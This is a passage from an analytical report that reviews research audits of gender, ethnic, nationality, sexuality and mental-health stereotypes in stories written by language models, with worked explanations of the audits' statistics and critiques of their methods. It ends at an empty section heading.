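Most generated stories never state a character's ethnicity, and an audit covers far more stories than anyone can read. Researchers therefore have programs infer identity from clues, usually pronouns for gender and first names for ethnicity. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, used the voter rolls of Florida, where 27 million people had stated their own race. For each first name they calculated

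*share of a race = voters with that name and that race ÷ all voters with that name*.

By this measure Maria is 72 percent Latina, so each Maria in a story adds 0.72 to the count of Latino characters and 0.28 to the counts of other groups. The method gives reasonable totals over many stories but can't determine the ethnicity of any one Maria. The Florida rolls also have no category for Middle Eastern people or Pacific Islanders, so Shieh and colleagues had to base their estimates for those groups on Wikipedia biographies.

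Names do not always show a character's gender. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), researchers asked ChatGPT for characters of a stated gender and collected 40 responses for each gender. It named eleven non-binary characters and six male ones Alex, so a program that saw only the names could not have told them apart. Pronouns can distinguish such characters, but a first-person story may contain no "he" or "she" for its narrator, and in a story with several characters the program has to work out whom each pronoun refers to.

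Sexual orientation is even harder to infer. Shieh and colleagues relied on the pronouns of romantic couples, so a bisexual woman with a husband counts as straight and a single gay man isn't counted at all. Names and pronouns give no information about most of the traits this report covers, such as schizophrenia, addiction or poverty. If the new baker is called David and the story never mentions his health, no program can tell whether he has a mental illness, and most readers will probably assume that he doesn't. The large audits of unspecified prompts have therefore measured mainly gender and ethnicity, but they still show how a default works and what happens when developers try to change one.

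### Who helps and who needs help

Between August and November 2023, Shieh and colleagues collected 500,000 stories from five leading models of the time, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. They wrote 50 scenarios: 15 about school, 15 about work, and 20 about love, friendship and family. Each scenario had a "power-neutral" version, such as an American student excelling in science class, and a "power-laden" version, such as an American star student mentoring a struggling one. Every model answered each of the 100 prompts 1,000 times, in 100 words or less.

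Shieh and colleagues used the neutral stories to measure which groups were left out. They divided each group's share of the characters by its share of the American population, so a ratio of 1 means proportional representation. White characters made up between 71 and 84 percent of the total, depending on the model and the type of scenario, with a typical ratio between 1.25 and 1.34. Every other ethnic group fell below 1, with typical ratios from 0.22 to 0.66. Women were slightly overrepresented, while non-binary characters appeared at about a tenth of the proportional rate. More than 97 percent of the romantic couples were a man and a woman. Couples of two women appeared at 0.28 times the expected rate, and couples of two non-binary people at 0.04 times.

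The power-laden stories measured subordination. Here the formula is

*subordination ratio = group's share of subordinate characters ÷ group's share of dominant characters*.

A ratio of 1 means that a group's members are as common among those who help as among those who need help, and a higher ratio means that they mostly need it. Because each of these stories has one character in each role, the ratio for a single name is simply one count divided by another. These are the counts for some common names in the school stories of all five models:

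| Name | Neutral story | Star student | Struggling student | Subordination ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.5 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.6 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 | 5 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 | none, as no Ahmed was a star |

The name Maria was rare except among struggling students, nearly one in five of whom had it. In one of Claude's stories, Maria has just moved from Mexico and is struggling in Spanish class, although Spanish is her first language. John, the star of the class, tutors her.

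The most quoted figures from the study are much larger. For Latino boys at school, Claude 2.0 had a ratio of about 1,309. Shieh and colleagues calculated this as the median across successively stricter cut-offs for how strongly a name had to indicate ethnicity. Such ratios are unstable because the denominator is very small. According to a later summary by Shieh and colleagues, Claude made Juan a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once, so a second star called Juan would have halved the ratio for that name. The count of 1,380 is much more reliable, and represents about one in eleven of Claude's struggling students. The strict cut-offs also exclude any Latino star student with a name like David, which doesn't strongly indicate ethnicity.

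Portrayals can be stereotyped even when the ratio of subordinate to dominant characters is low. In the scenarios about personal relationships, characters identified as Native American were dominant more often than subordinate, but in 18 of the 19 dominant portrayals their authority came from teaching someone a traditional craft, such as making dreamcatchers.

The results for sexual minorities rest on fewer stories but bear more directly on stigma. A search for "gay" and "transgender" in the workplace stories found two such characters in neutral roles, ten in subordinate roles and none in dominant ones. Most often, these characters had lost their homes after coming out. In a typical story, parents throw their daughter out, and a social worker called Elizabeth finds the girl in a hospital and arranges a foster home. The prompt specified a social worker who handles crises and did not mention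 sexuality. Such things do happen to gay teenagers, and a story about one of them could be very good, but these models almost never made the social worker, the doctor or the colleague who learns new software gay.

Llama 2 wrote 32 stories about money in which one partner was a non-binary character called Alex, and Alex depended on the other partner in all of them. In comparable stories about straight couples, the man supported the woman about two-thirds of the time.

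### The word "American" and a partial repeat

The prompts may have caused some of this. They described the star student as American and gave the struggling student no nationality, which could suggest a contrast between an American and a foreigner. To test this, Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, first searched the same 500,000 stories for characters of a stated foreign nationality or descent. In the power-laden stories, 8,919 such references were to the subordinate character and 145 to the dominant one, a ratio of 61.5 to 1. Italian characters accounted for 42 percent of the references to dominant characters, and nearly all of them were teaching someone to cook Italian food.

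They then generated 292,500 new power-laden stories with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model from 2025, replacing "American" with each of 195 countries in turn. Only 172 stories gave a character a nationality other than the one in the prompt, and that character was subordinate every time. Prompts about people from the United States produced 21 of these stories, the most for any country. The prompt's wording therefore matters a good deal, but it doesn't explain why the foreign character was always the subordinate one.

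The new model put a foreigner in the subordinate role in 1.4 percent of the stories about Americans, less than half the rate of about 3.6 percent among the power-laden stories in the old collection. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the change of model made little difference because they compare the 1.4 percent with an old rate of 1.8 percent. They calculated that rate from all 500,000 stories, half of which were neutral and had no subordinate role to fill.

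A journal version of the original study appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026, but the five models it tested date from 2023, and developers have since withdrawn many of them. The figures are best read as a record of what models did before developers had much reason to look at such prompts. *We Don't Talk About That* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2024) also found that English and Swedish stories often treated dominant identities as the default, so the pattern was not confined to prompts about Americans.

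### Talking animals

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) tested more recent models on a kind of story that developers had probably not thought about. They gave six models a line such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving" and asked them to continue it in up to three sentences. They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination (river, farm, kitchen or store) and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. They repeated each combination 50 times and obtained 23,800 stories.

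Talking animals are common in children's books, and human authors tend to make them male. Finkley and colleagues cite research showing that women and girls became steadily more common among human characters in children's books during the twentieth century, while female animals did not. Writers can also easily avoid giving an animal a gender by calling it "it".

A program sorted the stories by the pronouns that referred to the animal. It found feminine pronouns in 2.2 percent, masculine pronouns in 40.6 percent, and either a neutral pronoun or none in the remaining 57.2 percent. For comparison, Finkley and colleagues used 1,327 answers that readers of *The Pudding*, an online data journalism magazine, gave to almost the same prompt. In the readers' answers, 13.4 percent of the animals were feminine and 39.9 percent were masculine. The last column of the table below gives the feminine share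 among animals that had a gender, which can be calculated from the other columns.

| Writer | Neutral or no pronoun (%) | Masculine (%) | Feminine (%) | Feminine share of gendered animals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 22 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 3 |
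| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| All six models | 57.2 | 40.6 | 2.2 | 5 |
| All six models, river only | 65.6 | 31.6 | 2.8 | 8 |
| People, river only | 46.7 | 39.9 | 13.4 | 25 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, because everyone in the survey wrote about a river. In those rows, people wrote feminine animals about five times as often as the models did, slightly less than the sixfold difference that Finkley and colleagues report for all settings. The models also wrote fewer masculine animals than people did. The table may overstate the number of feminine animals, because when Finkley and colleagues checked a sample by hand, about a fifth of the stories that the program had labeled feminine were not.

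The type of animal mattered a lot, while temperature and destination made little difference. Birds were neutral in 96 percent of stories. Only 8 of 3,400 bears were feminine, and all nine of Mistral's feminine animals were cats. Non-binary characters were even rarer. Finkley said in a University of Washington (2026) article that about 3 percent of the human answers used "they", while the models used it for a single animal in only two stories.

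### Does neutrality erase?

Finkley and colleagues argue that a model that avoids gender to avoid bias can end up erasing women. They suspect that developers encourage neutral language as a safeguard, and that this removes the feminine characters but leaves many masculine ones. They extend the argument to race and sexuality, although they tested only gender. Their erasure charge covers the six components unusually fully, because the human answers provide an alternative and the stories continue a well-documented pattern of male animals in children's books.

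Their figures only partly support neutrality as the cause. If the models had left as many animals neutral as they did in the river stories but divided the rest as people did, with one feminine animal for every three masculine ones, nearly 9 percent of their animals would have been feminine. The actual figure was 2.8 percent, so neutrality alone explains less than half of the gap. The rest arises because the models chose feminine less often than people did when they assigned a gender.

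In the river stories, the models avoided gender for dogs less often than people did (36 percent compared with 43 percent). Yet across all settings they wrote only 19 feminine dogs in 3,400 stories, while people made about one dog in eight feminine. The most neutral models also didn't have the fewest feminine characters. OLMo 3 was by far the most neutral and ranked second for feminine animals, while GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and made nearly two-thirds of its animals masculine. Training GPT-5.1 to avoid "it" might therefore produce more male bears.

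Using "it" may not be a way of avoiding gender. People commonly call an animal "it", and in three sentences a writer may not need a pronoun. Almost half of the human answers left the animal without a gender, presumably not because anyone had trained the respondents to be careful. The human answers also favored male animals. They came from volunteers among one magazine's readers, so they are a useful comparison but a poor guide to fiction in general. Gender is harder to leave unstated in stories about people, since calling the new baker "it" would be bizarre.

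Still, neutral language can make a model look fairer than it is. A developer who counted only masculine characters in the river stories would rate the models as fairer than people, because the models wrote fewer such characters. Leaving out characters' health could have a similar effect, since readers usually assume a character has no disability unless the story mentions one.

### More women in almost every job

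Stories about people at work show the opposite bias. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Gemini, Gemma and Llama, to write the opening of a story about a character with a given occupation, 75 times for each of 106 occupations. The prompt asked for the character's full name, and a program inferred gender from the name. The program agreed with human labels for almost 99 percent of a sample of 3,000 stories, but it could classify characters only as men or women.

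Women made up between 65 and just over 80 percent of the characters in most models. They accounted for at least four-fifths of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in only five. Most lawyers and emergency medical workers in these stories were women, which is far from both American labor statistics and common stereotypes.

Chen and colleagues then ranked the occupations from most male to most female and compared each model's ranking with one from labor statistics and one from a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each job seemed. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two rankings put pairs of occupations in the same order. It ranges from −1, if they disagree on every pair, to 1, if they agree on every pair. All ten models agreed more with the stereotype ratings than with the labor statistics. For Gemma 2 2B, tau was 0.74 with the ratings and 0.66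 with the statistics.

A model can raise the share of women in every occupation without changing how the occupations rank. If it raised the share of women among carpenters from 5 to 40 percent and among nurses from 85 to 98, carpentry would still be the more male occupation. The claim that models follow stereotypes rather than reality is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The models' rankings resembled both the stereotype ranking and the real-world one, and for GPT-4o the difference was tiny, 0.57 compared with 0.54.

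The excess of women isn't universal either. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (Dimgba, Oba and colleagues, 2025) reports a difference of only about 2 percent between men and women across 25 occupations, even before any bias correction. The gaps between ethnic groups exceeded 10 percent.

### Whether corrections reach only the expected cases

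Both the animal study and the occupation study tested GPT-4o. In its stories about characters with jobs, the share of men was on average 19 percentage points lower than in the real workforce. Among its animal characters that had a gender, 93 percent were masculine. One explanation is that developers corrected the bias they expected. Researchers have tested models for gender bias in jobs such as doctor and nurse for years, but far fewer have tested for it in animal characters. The smaller gender gap in the work of Dimgba and colleagues also fits this explanation, if developers gave more attention to gender in occupations than to ethnicity.

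This is still an inference. No developer has confirmed it in these studies, and Walsh told the University of Washington that researchers can only "poke at" such models from the outside. To support the role of post-training, Chen and colleagues point to GPT-2 XL, an older model without the same kind of training, which made 82 percent of its characters male. But GPT-2 XL was also trained on different text and was far less capable, so the comparison doesn't isolate post-training. The prompts differ too. A model asked for a full name has to choose one, and most names suggest a gender, but it can write a three-sentence story about a pig without giving the pig a gender. That could explain why so many animals had no gender, but not why nearly all the others were male. The simplest rival explanation for the male animals is that the models learned from children's books in which the animals are male.

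To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to give both prompts to the same model before and after post-training, which they can do with openly published models such as OLMo 3. If the model wrote mostly male lawyers and mostly male bears before post-training, and only the lawyers changed afterward, that would be strong evidence for a narrow correction. It would also suggest that developers have done little about characters' health or disability when a prompt doesn't specify them, because developers would not notice these traits from the usual counts of names and pronouns.

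## What models attach to a character once a trait is named

A named-trait prompt gives the character a trait, as when a parent asks for a bedtime story about a girl or someone asks for a story about a baker with schizophrenia. The model has to invent the rest of the character. Researchers test whether the trait changes what the model invents by comparing stories about characters with and without it.

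Myra Cheng, Esin Durmus and Dan Jurafsky developed an influential version of this comparison in *Marked Personas* (2023). They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imagine being, for example, an Asian woman, and to describe themselves. They then looked for words that appeared significantly more often in these descriptions than in those of unmarked groups, the ones people assume by default, such as white people or men. These words included "petite" for Asian women and "resilient" for Black women. Neither is an insult, so a filter for offensive language would miss both. People who had answered the same prompts used fewer racial stereotypes than the models.

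In *Biased Tales*, Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues found that AI-generated children's stories contained 55 percent more attributes related to appearance when the protagonist was a girl rather than a boy.

*Marked Personas* covered only race and gender, and only in English. Its method requires researchers to decide in advance which group is the default. A much larger study from 2026 had none of these limits.

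### How StereoTales works

In *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), 23 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote about 650,000 stories. Such models do very well on tests that ask them to recognize a stereotype, and Claude Opus scored 99.7 percent on one widely used test. The researchers wanted to know whether the same models would avoid stereotypes when nobody had mentioned them.

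Each prompt asked for a story of about 200 words whose main character had one specified trait and was in one specified situation. The prompts covered 79 values of 19 traits, such as "non-binary" for gender or "low income" for income, and 36 situations, such as playing chess or applying for food stamps. Native speakers translated the prompts from English into nine other languages. Each model wrote one story per combination, or 79 × 36 = 2,844 stories per language, and 360 stories about a non-binary person across all ten languages.

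The researchers also asked the model to reveal many details about the character's background, and suggested religion, education, health and immigration status, among others. This gave them plenty to count, but few people request stories this way.

Three language models then read each story and filled in a form with the protagonist's 19 traits, marking an entry "unknown" when they disagreed or the text gave no evidence. The researchers checked 30 English and French stories by hand. The completed forms conflicted with their answers on about 5 percent of entries and listed "unknown" for another 9 percent that the researchers could fill in. They did not check stories in the other eight languages.

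The statistical analysis had two steps. For every pair of traits, the researchers first tested whether the stated trait made a difference to the other one, for example whether characters' occupations varied with their gender more than chance would explain. Where the difference was large enough, they looked for the particular combinations responsible, such as non-binary characters working in the arts. They kept a combination if it was statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. Lift compares how often two features occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

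*lift = P(a and b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))*

Suppose that out of 1,000 characters, 100 are non-binary and 200 work in the arts. If gender and occupation were unrelated, 20 of the non-binary characters would work in the arts. If 58 actually do, the lift is 58 ÷ 20 = 2.9. These counts are invented, but Le Jeune and colleagues report a lift of 2.9 for non-binary characters and the arts.

Lift is a relative measure, so a lift of 2.9 could describe a rise from 20 to 58 percent or from 1 to 2.9 percent. It can also become very large when the numbers are small. In one model's stories, the lift between being a child and being asexual was 116.7. Lift cannot exceed the total number of characters divided by the number in either group, so children must have made up less than one percent of the characters in that comparison, presumably because few stories about children mention a sexual orientation.

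Finally, 247 people living in the United Kingdom rated, on a five-point scale, how strongly they agreed that a combination reinforced a harmful stereotype. Each person rated 50 combinations, and about eight people rated each combination. The researchers called a combination harmful if its median rating was at least 4. Pooling all ten languages gave 784 combinations, of which 118, or 15 percent, were harmful by this standard.

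### Which associations the models share

Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. The table below gives examples, and its last column shows whether most raters thought the pattern was common in real-world data.

| Stated trait | What the stories attached to it | Models (of 23) | Lift | Mean harm rating | Common in reality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
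| Non-binary | Work in the arts | 23 | 2.9 | 3.9 | Yes |
| Low income | High school education or less | 23 | 2.6 | 3.9 | Yes |
| Poor health | A disability | 23 | 2.6 | 3.7 | Yes |
| Unemployed | Homelessness | 15 | 3.7 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Work in business, finance or law | Being Jewish | 12 | 8.8 | 3.7 | No |
| Non-binary | Being bisexual | 10 | 4.3 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Jewish | Work in business, finance or law | 9 | 2.4 | 3.9 | No |
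| Low income | Being an immigrant | 6 | 2.1 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Work in agriculture | Illiteracy | 5 | 7.7 | 4.6 | Yes |

The two rows about Jewish characters differ because they come from different sets of stories. In one, the prompt stated a profession and the model chose the religion. In the other, the prompt stated the religion and the model chose the profession. The lift of 8.8 is relative to the share of Jewish characters overall. If that share was 1%, about 9% of the characters in business, finance or law would have been Jewish, so the lift doesn't mean that most of them were.

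Le Jeune and colleagues argue that the models largely share their stereotypes, probably because they learned from similar text. Their data only partly support this. Of the 118 harmful associations, six appeared in all 23 models and 24 appeared in at least half, but 32 came from a single model. The overlap is still striking because the models differ so much in other ways. The researchers report in their online summary that GPT-5.4 made 60 percent of its protagonists women, while GPT-5 Mini made 60 percent of them men, but both gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts.

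Larger models did no better than small ones. Models that users rank more highly produced slightly more harmful associations, although the correlation was weak. This may be because better models follow instructions more closely. The prompt asked for demographic details, and the more of them a model supplies, the more associations researchers can find.

The raters were all from one country and nine in ten were white, so they could easily have missed stereotypes that matter elsewhere. Le Jeune and colleagues therefore treat their count of harmful associations as a minimum. But the count probably includes some doubtful cases. The link between living in the country and being retired qualified as harmful with a mean rating of 2.9, just below the middle of the scale. This can happen when a narrow majority agrees that an association is harmful and everyone else strongly disagrees. The raters also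 saw only a one-sentence description of each association, not the stories.

### The realism objection

Many of these associations hold in real populations. People with low incomes have less schooling on average, so a story about a poor woman who left school at sixteen isn't unfair to anyone. If a model gave half of its poor characters doctorates to avoid stereotyping them, its stories would be unrealistic and would hide one of the causes of poverty.

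Of the 50 associations that the raters found most harmful, 26 were judged by a majority to be common in real-world data and 18 were judged not to be. The raters were split or unsure about the other six. These judgments are the beliefs of a small panel and can be inconsistent. For example, the panel thought that illiteracy was common among farm workers but not among people with low incomes.

Le Jeune and colleagues reply that a pattern can be real and still be harmful. Even if poor people do tend to have less schooling, they argue, repeatedly casting poor characters as badly educated can reinforce class stigma. Engelmann and Susser made a similar argument about image searches for doctors and nurses. A novelist does nothing wrong by writing one poor character with little schooling, but a model may write thousands of them for readers who never see one another's stories.

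This reply assumes that repetition changes what readers believe. The experiments with film and television make that plausible, but a user who asks for only one story may never see the repetition.

Models can also be criticized for a lack of realism, because a realistic set of stories would include the exceptions. Suppose 60 percent of people with low incomes have no education beyond high school, compared with 40 percent of the whole population. Suppose also that in a model's stories the figures are 90 percent of low-income characters and 35 percent of all characters, a lift of about 2.6. The stories would be right that poor people are less likely to study beyond high school, but they would leave out three-quarters of those who did. Le Jeune and colleagues compared the stories only with one another, not with census figures, so their lifts can't show whether models exaggerate in this way.

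The objection is strongest for associations that are nearly true by definition. Of the 23 models, 22 linked low income with insecure work, and it is hard to see what else a fair model should do. The objection is weakest for the link between Jews and finance, which antisemites have used to justify persecution for centuries. Repeating that link would be harmful even if a labor statistic supported it.

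### Prompts in other languages

The associations varied with the language of the prompt, and the harmful ones varied more than the benign ones. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages. Stories from English prompts linked Latin American immigrants to little schooling and South Asians to asexuality. Stories in French, Italian and Dutch shared especially many harmful associations. A few harmful associations appeared in every language, including those between poverty and disability and between administrative jobs and women.

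One reason is that a story's language affects where its characters come from. Among characters whose origin was clear, 84 percent of those in Hindi stories were South Asian, and 80 percent of those in Portuguese stories were Latin American.

Le Jeune and colleagues predicted that prompts in a given language would produce more harmful associations about minorities in the places where people speak it. They conclude that this is generally true, but their detailed results are more mixed. In the 26 comparisons with enough data, harmful associations about the minority clearly increased in seven, decreased in four and showed no clear change in 15. French prompts produced more harmful associations about Jews and people from sub-Saharan Africa, and Dutch prompts produced more about people from the Middle East. None of the eight comparisons about Muslims showed an increase. An audit in English alone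 would still miss many associations, because many appear in only one or two languages.

Unexpectedly, harmful associations about Christians were more common in the seven languages whose speakers are mostly Christian than in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Of the Christians in English stories, 78 percent had low incomes, 46 percent came from Latin America and 47.5 percent were immigrants, so the apparent stereotype about Christians was mostly a stereotype about working-class Latin American immigrants. The share of immigrants is also hard to defend as realistic, since immigrants make up about 14 percent of the American population.

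This case shows a general weakness of the method, which examines two traits at a time and so can't show which trait the others depend on when several occur together.

### Associations the models themselves call harmful

Le Jeune and colleagues gave the 23 models the same rating task as the human panel. The models' average ratings correlated moderately with the human ones (0.62). Yet every model had written stories containing associations that it rated as harmful.

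Recognizing a stereotype in a rating task does little to help a model avoid it in fiction, because the two tasks are quite different. In the rating task, the model reads a statement that non-binary characters work in the arts more often than others do. When it writes a story, it has one non-binary character who needs a job, and illustrator is a good choice. The stereotype exists only across hundreds of stories, so to avoid it, the model would have to vary its choices across conversations it has no access to.

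The models also rated associations involving age, religion, education, income and immigration status as less harmful than people did, and those involving gender as more harmful. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to be especially careful about gender. That would fit the results for unspecified prompts, where the corrections seemed to cover only the expected cases. But the differences are small, between 0.1 and 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and a panel from another country might have produced a different pattern.

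### When a trait takes over a life

A 200-word story can give a character a job, a home and a marriage, but it has little room to show the character changing. A longer story might complicate the first impression or repeat it. StereoTales also recorded only demographic categories, so its data would not distinguish a disabled woman who runs the town from one whom everyone pities.

Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025, revised 2026), in *Unequal Voices*, looked instead at what characters talk about. They had four openly available models write letters of recommendation and role-play conversations between friends, with a doctor, with a landlord or at work, but not write stories. Each prompt used one of 32 phrases to describe a person. Some phrases identified the person as queer ("gay man", "trans woman"), some were unmarked ("woman"), and some identified the person as not queer ("straight man"). The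 last group is a control, because mentioning anyone's sexuality might prompt a model to write about it.

One prompt was a question to a friend about holiday plans. Playing a cisgender man (one who is not transgender), Google's Gemma 3 talked about his aging parents and a small gathering with his siblings. When it played a gay man, the character complained that his family didn't understand him and that an aunt had asked over Christmas dinner whether his boyfriend was just a friend. Conflict over identity becomes a problem when it keeps returning in answers to neutral questions, though the gay character's answer is believable and livelier than the first.

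To measure this, Ghosal and colleagues used a program that sorts texts into topics, and calculated each group's share of every topic. They then compared the groups with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

*JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)*,

where P and Q are the two groups' topic shares, M is the average of P and Q, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another. The result is 0 if the groups discuss the same topics equally often. It is 1, when measured in bits, if they have no topics in common. For example, if gay men talked about family conflict half the time and holiday plans the other half, while straight men talked only about holiday plans, the divergence would be about 0.31.

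In every setting and for every model, the queer characters' topics differed significantly from those of both other groups, with more discussion of pronouns, discrimination and conflict. In the medical conversations, queer patients talked disproportionately about sexual health or gender transition, while other patients had more varied complaints. Trans patients report the same experience with real doctors, and call it "trans broken arm syndrome" because a doctor may ask about their gender when they have come about a broken arm. The letters of recommendation differed much less between groups, so models can evidently write about a queer person without focusing on their being queer.

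Each model produced 18,600 texts per setting, enough for even a slight difference to be statistically significant. A smaller test with human readers gives a better idea of how large the differences are. Ghosal and colleagues removed all identity terms from 204 texts by each of two models and asked LGBTQ readers to guess whether the person was queer. The researchers estimated that the text revealed the person was queer in 38 percent of Gemma's texts about queer people and 74 percent of those by Meta's Llama 3.3. These estimates assume that readers guess at random when a text contains no clue. Readers also mistook about 29 percent of Llama's texts about non-queer people for texts about queer people.

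The right amount of difference is less clear. Ghosal and colleagues accept that a difference is justified when it follows a documented difference in people's lives, but in their statistical test they count any divergence from zero as a finding. A model that wrote gay men's Christmases exactly like straight men's would pass the test, but the result would be what Engelmann and Susser call erasure. The aunt's question belongs in some of these conversations, while in others a gay man could worry about his parents' health or forget to buy the turkey.

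### What countries are for

Nationality can limit a character's role in a similar way. In the 500,000 stories discussed in the previous section, Nguyen and colleagues found that foreign characters mostly appeared as the person who needed help. To see what kind of help each nationality needed, they counted how often characters from each country filled each of 150 roles, such as the doctor's patient or the new employee, and then grouped countries with similar patterns.

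Characters from India, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine formed one group, and in 59 percent of cases they were new employees mentored by an American software developer. In one such story, an engineer called John becomes the "American father" of a shy Indian recruit called Raj. Characters from Guatemala, Haiti, Kenya, Nigeria and four other countries were patients of an American doctor 57.5 percent of the time. Those from Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines and Vietnam were most often patients of an American nurse. All four countries have had a large American military presence, although the grouping used only the roles and not the text of the stories. No African nationality appeared in a dominant role.

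Nguyen and colleagues measured the variety of roles with entropy,

*H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₁₅₀ log₂ p₁₅₀)*,

where each *p* is the share of a group's characters who fill one role. Raising 2 to the power of *H* converts the result into an equivalent number of equally common roles. The Indian and Russian group had an entropy of 2.75, equivalent to about seven roles. The group that included France, Italy, Canada and Japan had 4.27, equivalent to about 19, and its characters were mostly friends and romantic partners.

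The pattern doesn't divide neatly between rich and poor countries. The most varied group, with an entropy of 4.66, included Mexico, China and Venezuela, but its most common role was still a student struggling in a foreign-language class.

The prompts for these stories specified only an American, so the results show which roles a model associated with Guatemala, not what it writes when asked for a Guatemalan character. The later GPT-4.1 Nano stories come closer to showing that, because their prompts put a character from each country in turn in the dominant role. Nguyen and colleagues looked for phrases that distinguished stories about the 135 members of the Group of 77, a bloc made up mainly of countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, from stories about all other countries. Phrases such as "mango tree", "bustling market" and "eyes sparkling" were characteristic of the Group of 77 stories,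 while "final exam", "clear explanations" and "coffee breaks" were characteristic of the others.

They think the difference makes the first group of countries seem primitive. One story about an insurance salesman in a Kabul market supports this reading, since it calls insurance "a foreign concept to many". But the method picks out distinctive phrases, which may not be common, so it doesn't measure how many of the stories contain a mango tree. Kabul does have busy markets, and local detail is a fault only if it replaces all other kinds of story, such as one about a Kabul student with a final exam.

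### Judgments about mental illness

The closest evidence on mental illness comes from tests that don't involve writing stories. Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) adapted a questionnaire that American sociologists have long used to measure public stigma. A model reads a short description of a person with symptoms of schizophrenia, depression or alcohol dependence, or with ordinary daily troubles. It then answers multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would be willing to work closely with the person or live next door. GPT-4o and Llama models showed significant stigma, especially toward people with schizophrenia and alcohol dependence, and larger models did not consistently show less.

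*Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (Sankar, Nafar and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to eating disorders, bipolar disorder, borderline personality disorder and psychosis (losing touch with reality). The researchers, who work at the online therapy company BetterHelp, had eight models explain their reasoning before choosing an answer. They found considerably more stigma in the explanations than in the answers.

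One vignette describes Mary, who has felt worthless and withdrawn for weeks. A model answered that it would probably be willing to have her marry into the family because depression is treatable. This counts as the unprejudiced answer, but Sankar and colleagues point out that the reason implies a person with a lasting illness would be less welcome. Another vignette describes John, who hears voices and paces his room at night. A model answered that it would not spend an evening with him because he might be dangerous and needed treatment rather than company.

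The study's clinicians also looked for the beliefs that recovery is impossible and that mental illness is a moral failing. They found neither in the passages they examined, so the models seem to have learned to avoid some old prejudices. But they still found the assumption that people with mental illness are dangerous, which is the prejudice most relevant to the violent baker.

These studies test judgments, which may be a poor guide to a model's fiction. StereoTales found that models write associations they judge harmful, so a model whose answers about John show no stigma could still make him a killer in a story. A model that answers that it would rather not spend an evening with John might also write about him with great sympathy, or have a neighbor fear him and turn out to be wrong. Researchers could test this by asking the same models to continue the vignettes as stories and counting how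 often John becomes violent. They could then compare the results with the Annenberg figure for violence by film characters with a mental health condition.

None of the story audits described here named psychosis, addiction, HIV, body size or a prison record in its prompts. The form in StereoTales has entries for health and disability, but a man with schizophrenia would at most count as having "some disability", as would a woman who uses a wheelchair. The 36 situations in StereoTales include going to jail and being arrested for drunk driving. Le Jeune and colleagues have released the stories, so other researchers could examine what sort of lives the models give to characters who are going to jail. But the stories can't show what a model would write about someone who finished a prison sentence ten years ago and is now applying for a job.

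## Kind portrayals that still stereotype

Automatic tests for offensive writing mostly measure tone. A sentiment test estimates how positive or negative a passage is, and a toxicity test estimates how likely readers are to find it insulting or threatening. These tests have a fair chance of catching the story in which the baker attacks a customer, but they are much worse at catching a benevolent stereotype because its wording is pleasant.

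VADER, a common sentiment program, looks up a text's words in a list where people have rated each word from very negative to very positive, then combines the ratings into a score between −1 and 1. Researchers usually count a text as positive if it scores above 0.05. A story about a neighbor who does a disabled woman's shopping every week, but never asks what she wants to eat, could be full of words like "kind", "help" and "smile". It would score well, because the score doesn't measure whether the woman has any say in what she eats.

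### What "despite" assumes

*Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* takes its title from a story that Meta's Llama wrote about career growth. Margaret is ambitious, and the sentence goes on to mention new opportunities, so a sentiment test would not flag it. The stereotype is in the word "despite", which implies that a woman of her age would normally be less eager. Because the narrator never states this, readers who would reject the claim that old people dislike change may accept it without noticing. Making Margaret more admirable wouldn't help, because the more eager she is, the more she seems like an exception.

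Small changes to the sentence remove the problem. Without its first three words, it describes a woman who wants a new job. "Despite the recruiter's remarks about her age, Margaret was eager to make a change" keeps the ageism but attributes it to the recruiter. A line by GPT-5 is harder to judge because its meaning depends on the rest of the story. The heroine learns to speak confidently "without apologizing for her age", which could mean that her age is something to apologize for or that her colleagues had made her feel that it was.

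Psychologists call the attitude behind Margaret's sentence benevolent ageism. People who hold it see old people as warm but not very capable, and therefore in need of protection. A 2025 study by Zizhuo Chen and colleagues found that language models expressed less hostile ageism than people did, but about as much benevolent ageism. This may be because post-training mostly removes what sounds unpleasant.

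A critic looking for benevolent stereotypes has to examine the plot as well as the wording: who makes the decisions, who helps whom, who solves the problem, and what the story presents as an achievement.

### What the filters passed

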